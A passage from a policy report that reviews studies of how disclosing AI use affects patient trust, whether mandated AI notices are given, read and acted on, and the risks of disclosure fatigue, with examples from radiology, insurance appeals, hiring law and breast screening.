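| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork. The differences between the three kinds of AI were small enough to be due to chance.

Researchers often measure such gaps with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Here it ranged from 0.16, for ratings of competence when the doctor used AI for administration, to 0.41, for willingness to book an appointment when the doctor used it in treatment. At 0.41, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read about AI would be keener to book than a randomly chosen person who had read about its use in treatment about 61% of the time, compared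 with 50% if the mention of AI had no effect. That is a fairly small effect, though it could matter to a doctor who depends on new patients.

The averages also don't show how many people would have chosen another doctor, and Findley and colleagues' test of materiality depends on that number.

An advertisement is an unusual way to learn about a doctor's software, and some people may have disliked the boast more than the AI. But the same researchers had found a similar reaction without any advertising. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and changed only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they thought it came from AI, or from a doctor working with AI, than if they thought it came from a doctor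 alone.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a larger effect. In June 2024 they described a "Doctor M", of average experience, to 1,762 US adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average intention to seek his or her help was:

- 0.63 if the doctor didn't use AI at all;
- 0.50 if the description didn't mention AI;
- 0.34 if the doctor used AI moderately;
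- 0.30 if the doctor used it extensively.

Chen and Cui's main estimate compares the first two groups combined with the last two, so it includes the benefit of promising not to use AI. For a doctor deciding whether to disclose, the more relevant comparison is between saying nothing about AI and disclosing moderate use. That gap is 0.16, or about 0.64 of a point on the original five-point scale. The equivalent gap for AI diagnosis in the advertising experiment was 0.45.

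One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and Cui gave ChatGPT as their example of AI. They suggest patients may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot. The woman with the chest scan might react less strongly to software built for reading scans. Political views had little effect, although Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to object more.

Doctor M gained 0.13 by promising not to use AI, so doctors who avoid AI have a reason to say so and those who use it have a reason to keep quiet. If the law required disclosure, most US doctors would have to give much the same notice, because most now use AI. A patient put off by one doctor's notice would often get a similar one from the next. These experiments compare a doctor who discloses with one who doesn't, so they may exaggerate how many patients each doctor would lose under such a law. They can't rule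 out that patients would trust all doctors a little less.

### What the software does, and when the doctor looks at it

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants. Each person read about four eye appointments and imagined being the patient. In some versions, the doctor examined images of the retina without AI. In others, AI software highlighted features of the images and sometimes also suggested a diagnosis.

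In the first experiment, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the suggested diagnosis made a statistically significant difference. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor formed a view before looking at the software's output.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 |
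| Highlighting, seen alongside the images | 5.51 |
| Highlighting, seen after forming a view | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 4.87 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after forming a view | 5.35 |

Compared with a doctor who didn't use AI, people trusted the doctor less only when the software suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed a view. They trusted the doctor more when the software used highlighting. Many participants said they worried that a wrong suggestion would influence the doctor, and some wanted the AI to serve as an independent second opinion.

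This is encouraging for the radiologist, whose software marks shadows and leaves the diagnosis to her. If she tells patients that it does only that, she may lose none of their trust, although some might take a mark as a sign that something is wrong. If she also records her own reading before she sees the marks, she can honestly reassure patients who worry that the software influenced her.

The participants were mostly students with jobs, averaging about 25 years old, so they may not react as a 70-year-old eye patient would. Schaffernak and colleagues also excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI, about 15% of respondents in the first experiment and over a fifth in the second. Real patients may misremember too, but including the excluded respondents left the results on trust largely unchanged.

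An American survey of 524 adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, seems to show less support for AI second opinions. For a complex case, 62.8% would most trust a doctor working alone, 26.7% a doctor who assesses the case and then consults AI, and 7.8% an AI diagnosis that a doctor checks. But these respondents compared the options side by side, while each German participant saw only one, as patients who get a notice usually do. A person can prefer a doctor without AI and still be content with one who uses it carefully.

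Trust also fell more readily than willingness to follow the doctor's advice. In the first German experiment, willingness was 5.55 without AI and 5.42 when AI suggested a diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. But all four appointments ended with worrying news, and people may follow advice after such news to be safe. The experiments didn't test good news. A patient told that her scan is clear might ask for another reading if she distrusts the software.

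### What patients learn about the software

A notice can also include how well the software performs. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of this information in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers first interviewed 24 patients in Arizona, most of whom preferred a cancer specialist to an AI laboratory even when told that the laboratory was more accurate. The researchers then collected 2,675 survey responses and weighted them to match the US population. In the weighted results, 52.9% chose a human specialist and 47.1% chose a clinic where AI did all the analysis.

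When the family doctor said the AI was proven more accurate, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%. If 45 people in 100 would otherwise have chosen the AI clinic, about 55 would now choose it. Presenting the AI clinic as the doctor's usual recommendation raised the odds by 25%. Most patients today don't face a choice between a person and a machine, since the doctor is likely to be the one using the AI. But the results suggest that people who are wary of AI can respond to evidence.

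*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a more recent study of 3,000 US adults. The researchers asked participants to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two possible visits, six times. The visits differed at random in several features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

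The AI's performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner. An AI as good as a general practitioner raised the chance by 19.1 points, about the same as having a clinician present (18.4). Approval by the Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital, while certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

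All the visits involved AI, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a visit without it. It does suggest that a notice that says only "We use AI to read scans" is worse than one that adds, if true, that the software performs as well as a specialist and that a radiologist will check its work. The fuller notice is also more useful, because the software's performance affects whether the patient should want a second reading.

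Disclosing a weakness in an AI's training data may not change patients' choices. Respondents preferred AI trained on data representing the whole population. But when told that the training data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy, they were no less likely to choose the visit than when they heard nothing about the data. They may have assumed the worst when told nothing, or they may not have seen why the data mattered. White people also made up 62% of the sample, so the average could hide a stronger reaction among the patients most at risk. A hospital that wants patients to understand such a weakness should probably state the consequence, such as a higher rate of missed cancers in people like them, instead of describing the data.

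### Messages that AI drafted

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested notices on replies to patients' messages, which doctors already use AI to draft. They sent invented exchanges to a patient panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 people responded. About 96% of the panel were past or current Duke patients. In each exchange, a patient wrote about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, and either doctors or the AI model GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Each reply had a label naming a doctor or AI as the author, or no label, and the researchers deliberately made some labels false.

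People preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. They rated these replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when a label named AI as the author than when it named the doctor, and 0.09 points lower than when there was no label. The label's effect was no greater when the reply concerned a possible cancer than when it concerned a prescription refill.

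The AI label therefore lowered ratings by less than the better writing raised them. If the two effects add up, a truthfully labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labelled reply from a doctor. Most people were satisfied in every case: 82% with a doctor's label, 81% with no label and 78% with an AI label. A hospital has little excuse for hiding the AI, given these figures. However, the human replies came from a few busy doctors writing as they usually do, so a doctor with more time might have matched the AI.

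Unlabeled replies did about as well as replies with a doctor's name on them. Cavalier and colleagues think people may assume that a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that sends unlabeled AI replies benefits from patients' false belief that a person wrote them.

The researchers also asked people to rank five possible notices, and 893 did. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, named the doctor as the author "with the support of automated tools". Duke's researchers wrote that their health system was adopting it. The notice is short and polite, but it doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. It also overstates the doctor's role if she only approved a finished draft. A hospital that chooses its notice by popularity may tell patients very little.

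### When doctor and software disagree

A doctor can also tell patients what the software concluded. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 US adults attended an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a common kind of talking therapy and offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. That opinion either supported the recommendation or didn't.

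When the AI agreed with the doctor, a chatbot called Dr. Alex, the recommendation seemed more credible but the doctor seemed lazier. When the AI disagreed, the medical question seemed more uncertain, and this reduced trust in the doctor. (Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links laziness to disagreement, but the paper's abstract links it to agreement.) These effects appeared when participants found Dr. Alex human-like. The study is weak evidence about hospitals because it had only 135 participants and no human doctor.

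Some support comes from people's own medical care. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, participants had used AI alongside real consultations, and most reported that it maintained or strengthened their trust in their doctors. They often felt more confident when the AI and the doctor agreed. But they had consulted the AI themselves, so they had no reason to think the doctor was avoiding work.

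Sundar, one of the Penn State researchers, suggests that doctors explain why the AI might disagree with them, for instance because its data came mostly from a different population. Chen, another of the researchers, suggests that a doctor could mention disagreement implicitly, by saying that one of her tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. Sundar's advice is better for the patient. If the radiologist sees nothing and the software marks a likely tumour, the diagnosis is less certain, and the patient may reasonably want a second opinion. If the doctor words the news so gently that the patient misses the disagreement, she may keep the patient's trust, but the patient loses the chance to act on the disagreement. Some of the trust that people lose in these experiments may have been unwarranted.

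### An experiment in which disclosure raised trust

Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez, of Ohio University, got a more favourable result when they gave 655 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, scenarios about a family doctor who uses AI. People trusted both the doctor and the AI more when the doctor was more open about using it, according to *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship* (Semancik, 2026).

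This result seems to contradict the other experiments, probably because the researchers tested something different. They used "transparency" to mean a doctor discussing how she uses AI and how much she relies on it. Participants also rated their trust in the AI, so presumably all of them knew that the doctor used it. The experiment therefore compared doctors who explained their use of AI well with doctors who explained it badly, whereas Reis and colleagues compared a doctor who mentioned AI with one who didn't. Patients may trust a doctor less when they learn that she uses AI, and then regain some of that trust when she explains how.

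Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that in one scenario at two September 2025 workshops, average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 out of 7 when participants had less clarity about the AI. The German participants, too, often wanted doctors to explain the software and its results.

Bansal's team also found that greater accuracy did not raise trust and sometimes lowered it, whereas accuracy mattered most to Bracic and colleagues' respondents. Bansal suspects that people fear a family doctor will stop thinking for herself if the AI is too good, but he warns against concluding that accuracy is unimportant. People choosing between two visits, with the AI's performance listed for each, may pay more attention to accuracy than people judging a single doctor.

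### Being found out

A doctor who says nothing about using AI keeps the patient's trust only until the patient finds out another way. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a series of experiments on this, though they concerned AI use at work generally, not in medicine. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even less if a third party exposed it.

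The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even with softer wording, such as statements that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people with a favourable view of technology. Trust seems to have fallen mainly because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate.

Long's *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports a similar pattern for public health messages. Disclosing AI use preserved the institution's credibility, but revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. When the writing was good and nobody mentioned AI, people didn't suspect it.

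Whether a doctor is better off telling patients about AI depends on how likely they are to find out. Suppose disclosure lowers each patient's trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Staying quiet then loses less trust on average if fewer than half of her patients find out. Few Americans know of any AI in their care, so the actual share seems much lower. A doctor acting only in her own interest may therefore do better to stay silent, even though exposure damages trust more than disclosure does. Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a compulsory disclosure policy if the employer enforces it strictly.

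A large institution faces a greater risk because one news report can inform everyone at once, as happened with UnitedHealth. A hospital that uses software to read thousands of scans might decide that a notice is an easy way to protect itself from a similar story, even if an individual radiologist would rather not mention the software.

### Patients in real care

Most of the people in these experiments were imagining an illness and a doctor they had never met. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much better evidence for judging her than one sentence about AI. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their own provider wouldn't change if the provider used AI. Some took the use of AI as a sign that a doctor was keeping up to date.

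Patients with a serious illness can also be fairly relaxed about AI when a specialist is in charge. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of prostate cancer diagnosis, 122 of 130 patients said they would be comfortable with AI helping to interpret their biopsy, as long as a pathologist was responsible for the final report. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes patients who trusted the human expert rather than the system. Nearly half of them had little or no familiarity with AI.

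Patients are warier when asked about AI itself. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 43.6% of more than 13,000 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. That is less than half the share of prostate patients who accepted AI under a pathologist's supervision, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

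Studies of real patients also have problems. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed patients at a public hospital that serves many poorer patients, but only 5% of those invited completed the survey, and the rest may well have felt differently. More importantly, all these studies asked patients for opinions. Nobody seems to have randomly chosen which patients to tell that software had just helped read their scans, and then measured the trust of both groups. The Duke study comes closest because nearly all its participants were real patients, but their messages were invented.

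A hospital could easily run such a trial by adding a sentence about the software to half of its scan reports and asking all the patients a week later how far they trusted the radiologist. It could also check whether the patients who were sent the sentence had noticed it. People in online experiments are paid to read the description, but a worried patient may skip straight to the result. If few patients read the notice, it could have almost no effect on trust.

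We might learn little about borrowers and benefit claimants from even a good trial with patients. The man who wants a car loan will probably learn about the software when the lender refuses him, so it would be hard to separate his reaction to the software from his reaction to the refusal. The home-care claimant can't switch to another agency if she loses trust in hers.

### Will the reaction fade?

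These results could soon be out of date. The Duke study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and Chen and Cui collected their data in June 2024. They found that people who often used AI themselves reacted less to a doctor's use of it. That suggests the reaction will weaken as AI becomes more common, much as Pruski expects the need for notice to fade. But people who claimed to know a lot about AI reacted slightly more, if anything, so familiarity may not always weaken the reaction.

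Opinion polls don't show a steady move towards acceptance. *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* found that 55% of 926 Americans surveyed in December 2019 expected AI to make health care somewhat or much better. A poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI in their own care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. In the same poll, 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Many Americans seem to have become used to asking AI about their health without becoming more comfortable with their doctors using it.

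## Does disclosure change outcomes?

Learning that her doctor used AI software can slightly lower a patient's trust in the doctor without changing her diagnosis. For a notice to change what happens to her, the hospital has to give it, she has to read it, understand it and act on it, and her action has to work. Some patients are lost at each of these five steps, and if 80% got through each one, only about a third would get through them all.

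### Will the institution give the notice?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to tell applicants when an automated tool screens them. Employers must also have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, and post a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for these notices and audit summaries in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

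The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some don't use such tools, and some may send the notice only after a person applies, and the students didn't apply. The city's definition also leaves out many tools, because it covers one only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one would owe applicants a notice. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and an outsider has no way to check. Colorado's presumption of material influence should make it harder for employers there to say that its law doesn't apply to them.

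The audits that employers did post were nearly all favourable. They give *impact ratios*, which compare a tool's selection rate for one group with its highest rate for any group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt US regulators to look for discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have a reason to withhold an unflattering audit, because it could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting it is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

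The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the 32 posted bias audits it checked, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same documents. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

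### Will people read it and understand it?

Even after an hour's training, the Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be bias audits actually were. In some apparent notices, the company said it did not use automated tools.

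Finding the right document didn't help applicants much either. Only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used, and *Null Compliance* found that none of the audits explained enough to help an applicant decide what to do. An applicant who objects to the tool can ask for another process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

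The home-care claimant would be better placed than a job applicant, because a notice could come in the letter about her hours, which she has every reason to open. But in Idaho, a care coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read such letters. People without disabilities have trouble too. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, cites earlier research in which a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with specific terms their health insurer used. A sentence saying that software "informed" a decision is short and simple, but the claimant couldn't tell from it whether anyone had looked at her case. People may also stop reading such sentences if they appear in every letter.

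### Will they do anything about it?

American health insurance has good data on what people do after a refusal. Insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Of the 2024 appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least partly, so insurers reversed about 9 of every 100 refusals in whole or in part.

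The newest figures, for 2025, cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. Appeals against these refusals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage rate is lower than the earlier figure, but that may not mean appeals have become harder to win, because KFF counted different cases. Federal inspectors have suggested one reason for the difference between programs. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the insurer may review the appeal more carefully the first time.

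Almost nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, so many patients with a good case must have given up or never started an appeal. Most of those refusals may still have been correct, since doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case, and some reversals only mean that the first request lacked a document.

None of these figures separates refusals that software influenced from the rest, so we can't use them to determine whether a notice about AI would lead more people to appeal. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI. For now, we can say only that the share of refusals appealed rose by four percentage points in five years, and that notices about AI are unlikely to have been the main cause.

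Social pressure may also keep people from acting on a notice when they want to. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which an adviser disclosed a financial interest in the advice. Participants trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could refuse privately. A patient whose radiologist asks her face to face whether she minds the use of AI software might say she doesn't for the same reason. She could answer more freely on a form at home.

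For borrowers, the evidence so far comes from the 1970s lenders whose refused applicants corrected their applications and got loans. It doesn't show how many applicants came back, or whether the others improved their credit. Researchers could now give half of a lender's refused applicants the usual short reasons and the other half a counterfactual explanation, then check a year later how many in each group had corrected an error or got a loan. They could also add a sentence about the software to half the letters in each group, to test whether it has an effect by itself.

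### Ten thousand refusals

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 requests from patients. If patients appeal 10% of these refusals and 80% of the appeals succeed, the insurer corrects 80 refusals. If a notice about AI raises the appeal rate to 15% and the success rate stays the same, the insurer corrects 120 and leaves 880 in place.

The extra 50 appeals depend on every earlier step. Perhaps the insurer includes the notice in 900 of the 1,000 letters, 450 people read it, 300 understand it, and 50 of them file appeals they otherwise wouldn't have. If only 225 people read it and everything else stays in proportion, the notice leads to only 25 extra appeals and 20 extra corrections.

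| What changes | Wrong refusals | Corrected on appeal | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Notice raises appeals to 15% | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |
| Notice and a clear explanation raise appeals to 20% and successes to 90% | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |
| The insurer makes a fifth fewer mistakes, with no notice | 800 | 64 | 736 |

In the last row, appeals stay at 10%. A notice alone would have to raise appeals to 33% to match that row's result. An insurer could make a fifth fewer mistakes by fixing the software or giving its staff more time for each case, and neither requires patients to appeal.

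The notice may help less than it does in this invented example. In Medicare Advantage, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 1,150 appeals and 930 reversals, far more than the 80 in the example. Either more than a tenth of the refusals there are wrong, or people with good cases are already much more likely to appeal than others. If people with good cases already appeal more, the extra appeals that a notice prompts may be weaker. If only half of the 50 extra appeals succeeded, the notice would correct 25 refusals instead of 40. It could also encourage appeals from people who were correctly refused. If another 5% of those 9,000 people appealed, the insurer would have 450 more appeals to read with nothing to correct. An explanation should do better here, because it gives people with a mistake in their file a specific reason to appeal.

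However, counting only corrected refusals misses the wider benefit of an appeal that exposes a fault in the software. A lawsuit by Arkansas claimants revealed that the state's formula had left out diabetes. Fixing such a mistake helps everyone with the condition, including those who never complained. An appeal is more likely to expose a fault like this if the claimant knows a formula was used, so a notice that prompts only a few appeals could still help many people.

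A regulator with the right data may not need patients to appeal. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers to report detailed data on prior authorisation for each type of service. Insurers received a great many requests for some services and approved nearly all of them. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorisation for many services, including physical therapy and, for cancer patients, radiology. This didn't require patients to read or understand anything. But the data covered how insurers treat requests, not AI, so a state that wanted to find faulty software this way would have to ask insurers where they use it.

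### What if people turn down useful AI?

A notice could also harm a person by leading her to refuse software that would have helped her. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much. It reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists look for cancer.

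Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rate of cancers found between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, though that difference could be due to chance.

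Suppose a programme like this one screens 100,000 women, of whom 700 have breast cancer, roughly the rate in the trial. The programme tells every woman about the AI, and 5% ask for two radiologists instead. About 35 of those 5,000 women have cancer. Screening would find 28 of these cancers with AI and 26 without it, so two women would be diagnosed later because they declined. If 20% of women declined, about nine would be diagnosed later. Each woman who declines has about a one in 2,100 chance of a later diagnosis as a result.

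That is a small risk for one person, and a woman who knows the figures can reasonably still prefer two radiologists. Informed consent is meant to protect that kind of choice. Someone who makes the same choice after being told only "we use AI" takes the risk without knowing it.

Her choice also affects others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports the trial's earlier finding that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If two radiologists read each of 5,000 mammograms, they make 10,000 readings, compared with about 5,600 with AI. If radiologists are scarce, the extra 4,400 readings could make other women wait longer.

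It would be worse if the notice frightened some women away from screening altogether. If 1% of the 100,000 stayed at home, about seven of them would have cancer, and AI-supported screening would have found five or six of those cancers. A woman who skips screening loses about twelve times as much chance of early detection as one who only declines the AI. The advertising experiment with an invented family doctor gives this worry some support, because people were less willing to make an appointment when the advertisement mentioned AI. But those people could easily have picked another doctor, while most women invited to screening have only one programme to go to.

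How serious this is depends on how many women decline AI, which a screening programme that offers the choice can count. Surveys are a poor substitute because respondents can say no to AI without having to ring the clinic. The calculations also apply only to software as good as the Swedish system. The woman with the chest scan can't assume that the software used on her scan is that good, and she would benefit from declining it if it works badly for patients like her.

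### Does having to disclose improve conduct?

A notice might work even if nobody reads it, because an institution that has to disclose its use of AI may take more care over it. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that disclosure can also make people less careful.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in six jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had handled the jars and been told a range of possible values, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Those who gained from high guesses exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they knew the guesser would be told how they were paid. The guessers didn't allow for this enough, so the disclosure left them worse off.

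Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may feel morally free to exaggerate once the person he is advising has been warned. He may also exaggerate because he expects that person to discount what he says.

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the guessers' half of the experiment online, giving people the average advice from the original. Their guesses were off by an average of $4.85 with the undisclosed advice and $6.49 with the more exaggerated advice and the warning. People with no adviser were off by $9.76, so even exaggerated advice was much better than none. A warning can therefore do harm if it drives people away from a knowledgeable adviser, and a notice about good screening software carries the same risk. Disclosure did help when an unbiased adviser was also available, which gives some support for pairing a notice about AI with the offer of a second reading.

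The finding that advisers give more biased advice when they must disclose their incentives has also held up. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had 97 pairs of people estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Only the adviser in each pair saw the whole grid, and advisers earned more if their partners guessed too high. Their recommendations were 29 dots too high on average when they could keep this incentive secret, and 92 too high when they had to disclose it.

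In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn money for accuracy instead. Of those who could keep quiet, 63% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. Disclosure improved the advice in this experiment, although it had made advice worse when advisers couldn't avoid the conflict.

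Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, or when the people they advise can punish them. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. This suggests that disclosure should reduce bias in medicine, where the norm is to put patients first.

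Cain and Banker are not convinced by these more hopeful experiments, though Cain has a stake in the argument as an author of the original study. They say the experiments made it too easy to catch a liar, because advisers often knew that their advice was false and the people they advised could find this out. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes what she tells her patients, so the prospect of exposure may not change her advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse even when advisers care about their reputations.

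This evidence is only loosely related to AI, because a radiologist doesn't normally earn more if her patient trusts the software, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But she might feel somewhat less responsible once the patient has been warned that the software can make mistakes, and so check its marks a little less carefully. A hospital could test this by telling half of its radiologists that patients will get a notice, and comparing how often each half accepts marks that the hospital knows to be false.

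The dots experiments suggest that disclosure is more likely to improve people's conduct when they can still change what they will have to disclose. A radiologist usually has to use whatever software the hospital has bought, but her managers can choose the software. If they had to tell patients that nobody had tested it at their hospital, they might decide to test it.

New York City's Local Law 144 has led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even though the city was barely enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. *Null Compliance* describes one company that said it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The law has therefore changed what some employers do, whether or not applicants ever find the notices. It is less clear whether applicants are better off, because recruiters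 at those companies now do the screening themselves, and the law doesn't require anyone to check them for bias.

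## Does frequent disclosure stop working?

A patient may read a sentence about AI carefully in her first letter from the hospital and skip it in her tenth. *Disclosure fatigue* is the decline in attention to notices as they become frequent or routine. It matters here because hospitals, lenders and agencies now use AI so often that a broad duty to disclose would produce many notices.

### Habituation, overload and resignation

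People use "fatigue" for three problems that need different solutions. *Habituation* means a person responds less to a notice after seeing it many times. *Overload* means a notice contains too much to take in, or arrives with too many others, so it can fail the first time she sees it. *Resignation* means she understands the notice but ignores it because she thinks nothing she does will make a difference.

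| Problem | How a hospital could test for it | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Change the notice's appearance for half of the patients who have already had ten | More of them notice it |
| Overload | Give half of the new patients one item and the other half twelve | Those given one item remember it better |
| Resignation | Keep the notice the same, but offer half of the patients a second reading | More of them respond |

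A hospital that only counts how many patients ignore its notice can't tell why they ignore it, or whether that is a problem. A patient who read the notice once and decided she didn't mind the software has no reason to read it again.

Resignation is probably common. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed 1,506 American internet users about marketers' use of their data and found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Patients may feel much the same about AI, since 53% of US adults told Yam and colleagues that they had little or no say over whether providers use it in their care.

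### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known argument that laws requiring disclosure don't work comes from *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Part of their argument is about quantity. Whalen's *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure* gives the example of an iTunes customer who is presented with 15,000 words before a 99-cent download, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every document were short, people would still get too many of them. Bubb's *TMI?* recounts the book's imagined day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. She has to pause the television to read the fine print in an advertisement, and then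 breakfast is a slog because there is so much packaging to read.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

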